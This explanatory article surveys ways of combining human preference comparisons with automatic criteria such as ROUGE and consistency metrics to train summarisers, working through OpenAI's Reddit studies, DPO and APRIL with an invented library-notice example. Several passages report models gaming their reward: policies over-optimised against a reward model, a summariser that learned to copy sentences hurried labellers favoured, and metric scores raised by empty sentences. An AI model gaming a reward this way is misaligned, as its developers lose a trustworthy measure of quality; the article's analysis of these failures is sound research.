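# Combining automatic quality criteria with human preferences to train summarisation models

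## Human comparisons, automatic criteria and four ways to combine them

In automatic summarisation, a computer writes a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Since about 2019, researchers have trained language models to do this using human feedback. People compare summaries, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Collecting these comparisons is slow, so several groups have tried to use fewer of them by adding scores that a computer can calculate alone, such as the length of a summary, the number of words it shares with a human-written one, or an estimate of whether the source text supports its claims.

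A preference comparison is one human judgement of which of two summaries of the same text is better. A method's label budget is the number of comparisons it uses. An automatic criterion (sometimes called a "programmatic proxy") is a quality score that needs no human judge when it is computed. A combined reward is a training signal that uses both preference comparisons and automatic criteria.

Human comparisons take a long time to collect. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, timed twelve volunteers and found that choosing between two news summaries took 43 seconds on average, and each choice yields only one bit of information. At that pace, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released with their Reddit summariser would take about 770 hours, though this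 is a rough estimate because the texts differ. A new task may also need new judgements. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* that people welcome invention in creative writing but object to it in an answer to a question.

### One text and three summaries

An invented notice makes the steps easier to follow:

The town library on Mill Street will close for repairs on 3 March. Workers will replace the roof, which has leaked since the winter storms. The council expects the work to take six weeks. Borrowers can return books to the town hall during the closure.

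Suppose a person has written a reference summary: "Mill Street library will close on 3 March for six weeks while workers replace its leaking roof." A model has produced three other summaries.

- The plain summary: "The library is shutting for about six weeks from 3 March so its leaky roof can be fixed."
- The copied summary: "The town library on Mill Street will close for repairs on 3 March."
- The false summary: "The Mill Street library will close on 3 March for six months while workers replace the leaking roof."

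The plain summary is accurate but a little clumsy. The copied one repeats the notice's first sentence and leaves out the roof and the six weeks. The false one reads best but changes six weeks to six months.

### From comparisons to a trained summariser

Developers start with a language model they have fine-tuned on human-written summaries, which is called the policy once further training begins. For each source text, they sample two or more summaries and show them to people. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, its earlier version, the human references and other baselines. They judged quality by how faithfully a summary conveys the source post to someone who can read only the summary. In evaluation, they split this into coverage (how much of the important information is included), accuracy (whether the summary's claims appear in the post) and coherence (how easy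 the summary is to read on its own).

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected comparisons instead of scores because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Each person picked the best of four outputs, which spread the effort of reading the source over more candidates.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a source text and a summary and returns a single number. The link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, A) is the score of summary A for source x, then

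$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Say that a half-trained reward model gives the plain summary 1.2 and the copied summary 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 would choose the plain one. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people really made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

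$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the summary that the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. If the person chose the plain summary, the loss is 0.37. If they chose the copied one it is 1.17, and the correction to the network is correspondingly larger. Only differences count: adding five to every score changes no prediction. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the reference summaries averaged 0.

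With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning takes over. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, in both OpenAI projects) makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The policy does not receive the bare score, however. It receives

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty. It is called a KL penalty because the logarithm is, on average, equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how much they differ. With β at 0.1, a summary that training has made ten times more likely receives a penalty of 0.23, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.97. The penalty is 0.46 for a summary that has become a hundred times more likely.

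Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can still be trusted. Without the penalty, training can over-optimise the policy, so that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They started from the same objective, reward minus KL penalty. The policy that maximises it has a known form, and one can turn that form around to express the reward through the policy:

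$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), a sum over all possible summaries. But it depends only on the source text, so it cancels when one summary's score is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Putting the expression into the loss above gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

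$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training with DPO resembles ordinary classification on preference pairs and requires no sampling from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty still enters implicitly through the reference model. DPO simplifies the computation, but people or an automatic method must still label the pairs.

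### Three kinds of automatic criteria

The simplest criteria use plain code to count words, check a length limit, or measure how much of a summary repeats the source. The best-known family, ROUGE, counts overlap with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision, and F1 is an average of the two. Anyone can check the result by hand. However, ROUGE measures only wording, and *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeats the standard objection that two summaries can share most of their words and still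 differ in correctness.

Trained classifiers are meant to assess meaning. They include most factual-consistency metrics, which estimate whether the source supports a summary. Some generate questions and compare the answers found in the source with those found in the summary; others use a model of textual entailment, which estimates whether one passage follows from another. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) pairs every summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the best entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. In its worked example, the three summary sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67 and the low score identifies the unsupported third sentence. When given the whole document and the whole summary at once, the same classifier returned a high score of 0.91 despite the error.

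Consistency in this sense is judged only against the source, so a summary that adds a correct fact from outside it is accurate but inconsistent.

A prompted language model is the most flexible judge, and has been a common one since about 2023. The developer describes the quality in words and asks a general-purpose model for a score. The model may rely on its own knowledge instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on documents from ConflictBank, a dataset that includes Wikipedia articles altered to support false claims. In about 3% of cases, it scored a summary that was true but unsupported by the document above one that the document supported. With unaltered documents, it made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases. Newer models still need checking. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and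 Practical Eval Pipeline*, gave the same scoring prompts to four models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured an average agreement of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical scores. They raised it to 0.96 by splitting each prompt into yes/no questions and training a small model to predict human ratings from the answers. Their evidence comes from one dataset, and the improvement relied on human labels.

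Only plain code is programmatic in the strict sense, and Nguyen and Ghose make the same distinction when they contrast "purely programmatic tests" with tests that call a language model. Classifiers and prompted models have errors learned from data, which no one can find by reading the program. Mujahid and colleagues tested six consistency metrics on rewordings that kept the meaning intact, and the scores from all six changed to some degree. Entailment classifiers also learn from large crowd-sourced collections of sentence pairs, so a label budget that counts only summary comparisons leaves out human work done earlier for another purpose.

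The library notice shows how far the criteria can diverge. In the table, ROUGE-1 is the F1 score based on exact word matches. Consistency is the number of supported claims (start date, duration, reason for closing), counted by hand in place of a consistency metric's estimate.

| Summary | Words | ROUGE-1 against the reference | Share of its words found in the source | Claims the source supports |
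|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |
| Copied | 13 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| False | 18 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2 of 3 |

The false summary scores by far the highest on word overlap because it shares 15 of the reference's 17 words. Correcting "months" to "weeks" would raise its score only from 0.86 to 0.91. The copied summary ranks first on brevity and on closeness to the source. The consistency count penalises the false claim but does not separate the plain summary from the copied one, which has no errors because it says so little. A real metric might do worse than the hand count, since the plain summary draws on three source sentences at once and a method that checks for support in one sentence at a time could mark it down.

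The plain summary is not the sole top scorer in any column, although a reader who wants to know what is happening to the library would probably choose it. Some weighted combination of consistency and coverage would rank it first. The right weights depend on what readers want, and human comparisons are the evidence for that.

### Four ways of combining the two

An automatic criterion can serve as a prior score, a starting opinion that comparisons then correct. Gao and colleagues score a summary y of source x as

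$$U(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\,h(x,y) + \lambda\, w \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

where h is a hand-written quality score, φ is a list of numbers describing the summary, w holds weights learned from comparisons, and λ lies between 0 and 1. (Their own symbol for λ is β, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Let h be the share of words found in the source. On h alone the copied summary beats the plain one by 1.00 to 0.50. If a few comparisons have taught the learned part to give them 0.2 and 0.9, then with λ at one half the plain summary leads by 0.70 to 0.60. The possible saving is that the ranking is already better than chance before anyone has compared anything, so the comparisons need only repair it.

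Criteria can also be input features of the reward model. Nath and colleagues give the reward model a few quality scores instead of the text. A small model with so few inputs has far less to learn than a language model that has to work out from raw text which qualities matter, so it needs fewer comparisons. The plain and false summaries have the same length, so if length and consistency are the only inputs, a single comparison between them moves the weight on consistency in the right direction. However, two summaries with the same feature values get the same score no matter how many people prefer one of them, so the model can learn only the preferences that the chosen features capture.

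A criterion used as a labeller produces extra preference pairs. A labelling function is a short rule that picks the better of two outputs or abstains. The rule "prefer the summary with the larger share of supported claims" picks the plain summary over the false one but abstains between the plain and the copied. Between those two, the rule "prefer the shorter" picks the copied one. *Snorkel* (Ratner, 2017) describes a system that combines such noisy votes without knowing the right answers. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) applies it to preference data, combining the rules to estimate the probability that one response is preferred. If the rules are right often enough, people need to label only a small set and the rules can label the rest. The resulting pairs can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO.

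The last option leaves the reward model alone and adds the criterion as a term in the reward during policy training:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \alpha\, c(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here c is the criterion and α its weight. Rewards with a consistency component predate the OpenAI work; Laban and colleagues list several, including one from 2018 that combined an entailment score with ROUGE. Adding such a term to a learned reward might reduce the number of labels needed, because it directly penalises a fault that people would otherwise have to point out in many comparisons. The weight can determine which summary scores higher. Suppose the reward model gives the false summary 1.5 and the plain one 1.2 because the false one is more fluent, and let c be the share of supported claims. Ignoring the KL penalty, the plain summary leads by 2.20 to 2.17 when α = 1,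 but the false one leads by 1.83 to 1.70 when α = 0.5. Checking the choice of α also takes human judgements. A larger α also gives the policy more reward for exploiting the criterion's mistakes, which can be easy to find. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of several consistency metrics by appending sentences with no content.

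## OpenAI's Reddit summaries, trained on comparisons alone

A combined reward saves labels only if it works as well as training on human comparisons alone, with fewer comparisons. The baseline comes from two OpenAI projects, published in 2019 and 2020. Both used TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters themselves. The largest models had 774 million parameters in the first project and 13 billion in the second, which is small by present standards.

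### The 2019 models learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on TL;DR and on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with short highlights as references. They tried 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 human labels. Each label is a choice among four summaries, which implies three pairwise preferences, so 60,000 labels hold more information than 60,000 pairwise comparisons.

In most runs, the team collected labels online, meaning that people judged summaries from the policy as it changed and the team kept retraining the reward model on the new labels. In the offline run, people judged only summaries from the original language model. People preferred the online TL;DR model to the offline one 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. Both figures favour online collection, although each comes from comparing only one pair of trained models.

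Judges preferred the 60,000-label TL;DR model to a conventionally fine-tuned one on 97% of posts, and to the posters' own summaries on 96%. However, the model won only 45% of the time against a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the post. The model had also learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on the news articles. It would probably have produced the copied summary of the library notice.

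Copying had one real advantage. When the researchers checked 30 TL;DR summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying model and 8 from the conventionally fine-tuned one. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something different from the quality they wanted the model to learn. On TL;DR, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for the second figure; the 38% comes from the appendix.)

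The number of labels had no clear effect. The 60,000-label TL;DR model beat the 15,000-label one on 79% of posts but the 30,000-label one on only 40%. With 1,024 posts per test, the standard error from sampling posts is about 1.6 percentage points, so most of the shortfall against the 30,000-label model must come from differences between training runs or from poor labels.

Ziegler and colleagues aimed their method at tasks where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". They assumed this was true of summarisation, with support from earlier work on ROUGE, but tested an automatic reward only on another task, continuing a story in a cheerful tone. In 77% of cases, judges preferred a model trained on 5,000 human labels to one trained on a sentiment classifier's scores.

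### The 2020 models and their 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues put most of their effort into better labels. They abandoned online collection, sent labellers large batches of pairs, and retrained between batches on everything collected so far. OpenAI says it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so that nobody gained by rushing. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss.

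Stiennon and colleagues report that this careful work took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, so the earlier estimate of 770 hours is much too low. The labels accumulated over four rounds. The counts in the paper's appendix add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first reward model, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the last.

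Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset that both had labelled, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for choices among four options. They set a rough limit on a reward model's accuracy, because the model can hardly predict one labeller's choices much better than other people can.

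Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally fine-tuned model ten times as large. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version, the figure was about 70%. Labellers liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write them, so correcting for length lowered this to 65%.

The count of comparisons leaves out the summaries used for the initial fine-tuning. These came from a filtered set of 123,169 posts, and Reddit users had written them for free. A new domain might have no such supply. OpenAI also never tested paying labellers the same money to write good summaries instead of comparing them, so the project does not show that comparisons were the best use of the budget.

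The size of the labelling budget depends on whether it includes comparisons used for evaluation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyses the released data and, after exclusions, includes 92,842 comparisons from the training split and 84,625 from the validation splits. The validation comparisons were used mainly for evaluation, and a developer who saves on training labels still has to pay for evaluation.

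### What halving the labels would cost

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the two effects simply add, the change in accuracy is

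$$\Delta A \approx 1.1 \log_2 \frac{N}{N_0} + 1.8 \log_2 \frac{M}{M_0}$$

where N is the number of comparisons, M is the number of parameters, and N₀ and M₀ are the starting values. Halving N makes the first logarithm −1, so it costs 1.1 points. The last column of the table shows how much larger the reward model would have to be to win the loss back.

| Comparisons | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Model size needed to compensate |
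|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 0 | 1.0 times |
| 32,000 | −1.1 | 1.5 times |
| 16,000 | −2.2 | 2.3 times |
| 8,000 | −3.3 | 3.6 times |

Training the reward model on less data would reduce its accuracy only slightly. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs of summaries written by a supervised model, 20 points above chance. Halving the data would remove about a twentieth of that advantage, and discarding seven-eighths would remove about a sixth.

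This makes "the same accuracy with half the labels" a weak claim for any combined reward. A developer who threw away half the comparisons and added nothing would lose only about a percentage point of accuracy. A fair test therefore needs a control that uses the reduced number of comparisons without the automatic criterion, and enough precision to detect small differences. At 70% accuracy, a test set of 1,000 comparisons gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the loss from halving the comparisons. Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 copies of each reward model from different random starts and kept the best.

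The curve also measures only how well the reward model predicts choices, and the quality of the finished summariser may fall faster than that accuracy. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies increasingly hard against an earlier reward model, labellers at first preferred the results but later disliked them, even as the predicted scores kept rising. A reward model built from fewer comparisons might fail sooner in such training.

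### Why ROUGE could not replace the labels

Human comparisons would be unnecessary if an automatic criterion were enough, and researchers had already tried training on one, ROUGE. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser this way. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words at random from its predictions and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher on ROUGE than the other, and less likely if it scored lower.

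This raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, from 35.5 to 39.1 out of 100 on CNN/Daily Mail. But human judges found these summaries the least readable of those they compared. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) describes the summaries' ratings as consistently low for both readability and relevance.

Paulus and colleagues' remedy was to mix the ROUGE objective with ordinary training on human-written summaries:

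$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{ROUGE}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{text}}$$

The second term penalises the model for failing to predict the next word of the reference, which keeps its language close to human writing. The weight γ sets the balance between the two terms. The mixed version scored 36.9 on ROUGE-L, lower than the version trained on ROUGE alone, but produced more readable summaries. It is an early example of using human data to limit over-optimisation of an automatic criterion, though the data were written summaries, not comparisons.

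Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, explained why ROUGE is a poor reward for training. It ranks summarisation systems fairly reliably when averaged over many documents, but a policy in training is scored on each individual summary, where ROUGE is much weaker. They used 2,500 existing summaries of 500 news articles, each rated by five people. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the average ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and among the top two for the five summaries of its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good, 39% met this definition.

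A reward model trained on the same ratings, converted into preferences between summaries of the same article, did better. It reached a correlation of 0.51 without needing a reference summary, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were in fact good. The team also tried a more rigid design, which scored a summary by its similarity to the source minus its internal repetition. Its best correlation was 0.40, so fixing the criteria in advance lost some of the information in the ratings. The ratings covered 2,500 summaries, each rated five times, for a total of 12,500 human judgements.

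Böhm and colleagues then retrained an existing summariser with the learned reward in place of ROUGE. Its ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, yet readers rated the new version higher on 75% of articles and the original higher on 15%. This test covered only 20 articles and three readers, and the new version also had a length limit. In a second system, which selects whole sentences from the article, they added a fixed bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences. This is a small example of a combined reward, so the system's good ratings cannot be credited to the learned part alone.

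Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger models. For pairs of summaries from the same model, the table gives the percentage on which each criterion chose the same summary as a labeller. Copying is the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that occur in the same order in the post.

| Criterion | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B model trained on comparisons |
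|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Copying | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |

On the supervised model's summaries, the simple criteria predict people's preferences slightly better than chance, and ROUGE predicts them no better than a word count does. Summaries from the model trained on comparisons are harder to tell apart, even for people. The reward model still predicts 62% of people's choices between them, while ROUGE does no better than chance. An automatic criterion may therefore help most at the start of training, when many summaries have obvious faults, and become less useful as the policy improves.

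Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models using best-of-N selection, which means generating N summaries of a post and keeping the one that scores highest. They generated the summaries with the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and asked people to judge the ones selected. A larger N selects more strongly for a high score, and they tested values up to 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, one of which was trained on only about 75% as many comparisons as the final version. ROUGE did worse even though it was calculated using a human-written reference for every post, which the reward models did not have.

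### Which comparisons are worth paying for

One way to get more from a labelling budget is to improve each label, for example by asking several people about the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But three votes per pair leave a third as many pairs, which on the curve above would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points before any benefit from cleaner labels. They usually collected one vote. Discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, although those labels improved it less than confident ones did.

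Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied disagreement more directly. They took the pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' data that several people had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set spanning the range, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

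The set spanning the full range of agreement gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set gave by far the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor explain that people agree when one summary is plainly better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. Pairs that split the voters almost evenly are hard to learn from alone. Agreement also affected which qualities the reward models' scores tracked. On news summaries, the full-range model's scores correlated best with expert ratings of relevance (0.74, against 0.51 for the high-agreement model), while the high-agreement model's scores correlated best with expert ratings of factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35).

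The low-agreement pairs clearly gave poor results, but the ranking of the other three sets is less certain. The random set resembled the one spanning the range, and 1,267 test comparisons cannot reliably separate models that differ by a point or two. The researchers also used the reward models to train a small summariser, but they judged its output with ROUGE, which is weak evidence for the reasons given above. The 2,000 comparisons represent more than 2,000 human judgements, because the selection favoured pairs with many votes. The two examples printed in the paper had 22 votes each.

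Even so, the experiment suggests dividing the labelling between automatic criteria and people. Gooding and Mansoor propose that developers generate pairs with an obvious quality gap and label them automatically, leaving people to judge the subtle ones. The reward model would still train on pairs of varying difficulty, and human effort would go to the cases where simple criteria are least reliable.

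### Label needs since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 scaling curve with a current language model. If the effect of model size continued beyond 13 billion parameters, each further doubling of model size would help roughly as much as tripling the number of comparisons, and modern summarisers would need far fewer than 64,832 comparisons. That extrapolation is risky because the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already nearly as accurate as a single human.

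Recent work has concentrated on active learning, which means choosing the most informative pairs to label. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this in 2019. *ActiveDPO* (2025) applies it to DPO on TL;DR, aiming for better results from fewer human annotations. In its experiments, a reward model trained on the old human comparisons, rather than people, labelled the new summaries. The same model evaluated the results. Any reduction in human labelling is therefore simulated, and real labellers might be noisier. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), also tested on TL;DR, mainly reduces computing time. It chooses pairs much faster than an existing selection method and reaches comparable accuracy.

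Choosing examples carefully may matter less as the annotation budget grows. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) studied which documents to give to human summary writers, a related problem that involves no comparisons. Selection helped most with a budget of 150 examples. With larger budgets its advantage over random choice narrowed, and in several tests random choice did as well or better.

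The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which used general instructions and answers instead of summaries. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs outperformed training on 60,000 pairs selected at random or by other existing methods. A reward model needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match one trained on a full dataset built without active selection, and random selection also worked well for training reward models. How many labels a developer can save may therefore depend on whether the comparisons train the policy directly or train a reward model first.

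## APRIL, where a hand-written score supplements ten comparisons

OpenAI trained one summariser for all posts and readers. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), by contrast, designed *APRIL* (Active Preference ReInforcement Learning) to adapt a summary to one reader and one set of news articles after as few as ten comparisons. Ten comparisons are too few to teach a model what a good summary is, so the system starts from a hand-written score and uses the reader's choices to correct it. Gao and colleagues extended the work in 2019 with new algorithms and a study of how reliably people choose.

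APRIL was meant to improve on SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information), an earlier method that also learns from choices between two outputs. SPPI makes one small adjustment to its scoring weights after each choice and never uses that choice again. It also tends to show pairs with a large estimated difference in quality, which quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but rarely compares two good ones. In tasks such as machine translation, it needed hundreds of thousands of choices, even from simulated users who made no mistakes.

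### The two stages

APRIL builds extractive summaries, which consist of whole sentences copied from the articles. Before the comparisons begin, a program assembles thousands of candidates of up to 100 words by picking sentences at random. In the first stage, the reader compares pairs of candidates, and the system fits a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. The learned score is a weighted sum, w·φ, where φ is a list of 200 numbers recording which of the topic's most common word pairs a candidate contains and w is the list of learned weights. The system then combines this score with the heuristic h, giving U = (1 − λ)h + λw·φ.

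The heuristic comes from Ryang and Abekawa's 2012 work. It rewards a summary for covering the articles' content, penalises repetition, and needs no human-written reference. Rioux and colleagues proposed a different reward of the same kind in 2014, and APRIL takes its list of word-pair features from their work.

The second stage searches for a better summary than the reader has seen. One of the test collections averages 265 sentences per topic, and choosing four of them in order allows nearly five billion summaries. The system cannot score them all, so it uses reinforcement learning to build summaries one sentence at a time. A finished summary earns a reward equal to its rank, meaning the number of candidates with a lower U. Temporal-difference learning estimates how promising each unfinished draft is, and the policy favours sentences that lead to promising drafts.

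The system can use the ranking to reward any number of practice summaries without asking the reader more questions. In the 2019 experiments, it produced 3,000 practice summaries per topic. On an ordinary computer, this took about 30 seconds with a simple linear estimator and two minutes with a small neural network.

### Two comparisons that overturn the heuristic

Suppose that three newspapers report the closure of the Mill Street library. Their sentences cover the roof repairs, the cost to the council, and where to return books. A reader wants to know about the repairs and the returns. To keep the arithmetic short, let φ have one entry per subject, equal to 1 if the summary covers it, and let all the weights start at zero. After each choice the weights change by

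$$(1-P)\,\big(\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the chosen summary, y_l the rejected one, and P the probability that the model had given to this choice. (The real system takes much smaller steps.)

The reader first compares summary A, which covers repairs and cost, with summary D, which covers only returns. She has books to return, so she picks D. The model had given this choice a probability P of 0.5, so the weight on returns rises to 0.5 and the weights on repairs and cost fall to −0.5. Next she compares D with C, which covers only cost, and picks D again. This time P was 0.73, so the weights on returns and cost move by only 0.27, to 0.77 and −0.77. She never sees summary B, which covers exactly what she wants.

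| Summary | Subjects | Heuristic h | Learned score | U at λ = 0.1 | U at λ = 0.5 | U at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs, cost | 0.90 | −1.27 | 0.68 | −0.18 | −1.05 |
| B | Repairs, returns | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| C | Cost | 0.30 | −0.77 | 0.19 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| D | Returns | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The heuristic alone puts A first. With λ at 0.5, two comparisons move B to the top. With λ at 0.1, the reader's choices have too little influence and A stays first. With λ at 0.9, D wins because the learned score penalises summaries that mention repairs. The reader saw only one such summary, and she rejected it for another reason. Further comparisons would correct the mistake, but the heuristic already reduces its effect by giving B credit for its coverage. The real system has to set 200 weights from ten choices, so such mistakes should be common.

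The right λ therefore depends on how many comparisons there are. In 2018, after preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues set it to 0.3 for ten comparisons and 0.7 for a hundred. In 2019 they used 0.5 throughout. Later methods also learn corrections to a fixed reward, but few work with so little human data.

### Choosing the questions

APRIL uses active learning to select which summaries to show. In 2018 the best strategy was to ask about uncertain candidates, those whose learned scores translated to a probability near 0.5 of being the best summary. In 2019, Gao and colleagues also tried asking about dissimilar summaries, typical summaries and summaries with large estimated gaps in quality, and tested 56 weighted mixtures of the four strategies. Forty-eight mixtures beat random choice, and 27 beat SPPI's way of choosing. Asking about dissimilar summaries alone did almost as well as the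 best mixture, so they used only that strategy. Dissimilar summaries usually differ more in quality, which makes the reader's answer more reliable.

The 2019 version also kept one summary from each pair for the next comparison, so a reader making ten choices reads 11 summaries instead of the 20 needed under SPPI.

Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2020), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimization*, found a flaw in the 2018 strategy. A probability near 0.5 can mean that the system has little information about a summary, or that many comparisons have already shown it to be mediocre. The strategy does not distinguish these cases, so it may waste questions on mediocre candidates.

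### What ten comparisons added

Gao and colleagues tested the system on news collections from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) of 2001, 2002 and 2004. These have 30, 59 and 50 topics respectively, with about ten articles per topic and reference summaries by human experts. The budgets were 10 and 100 comparisons per topic, and they added a budget of 50 in 2019. A program simulated the reader in these experiments.

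The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from the 2019 paper, using the neural version of APRIL. For the last column, the system trained directly on a score calculated from the reference summaries, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

| Collection | Heuristic alone | SPPI, 10 comparisons | APRIL, 10 comparisons | APRIL, 100 comparisons | Reward from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2001 | 0.325 | 0.323 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.452 |
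| DUC 2002 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.483 |
| DUC 2004 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.407 | 0.492 |

APRIL's lead over SPPI at ten comparisons is small but statistically significant on this measure in all three collections. APRIL closed between 8% and 13% of the gap between the heuristic and the ceiling with ten comparisons, and between 18% and 29% with a hundred.

The 2018 paper claims that APRIL with ten comparisons matches or beats SPPI with a hundred. The significance of this tenfold reduction depends on the simulated reader. With a reader who made no errors, a hundred comparisons raised SPPI's ROUGE-1 on DUC 2001 from 0.323 to 0.353, and APRIL reached 0.357 with ten. With the more realistic simulated reader of 2019, SPPI reached only 0.325 after a hundred. Beating a method that has learned almost nothing is weak evidence that APRIL needs fewer comparisons, so the heuristic alone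 is the more informative baseline.

### Separating the heuristic from the active choice of questions

SPPI differs from APRIL in how it chooses questions, how often it uses each answer and how it treats the heuristic, so we cannot tell from comparing them which difference mattered. Other results in the 2018 paper are more helpful. On DUC 2004, the heuristic's ranking of candidates correlated at 0.304 with the ranking by the simulated reader's scores. Ten well-chosen comparisons raised this to 0.370 if the reader made no errors. When Gao and colleagues dropped the heuristic and ranked by the learned score alone, no querying strategy beat the heuristic at ten comparisons.

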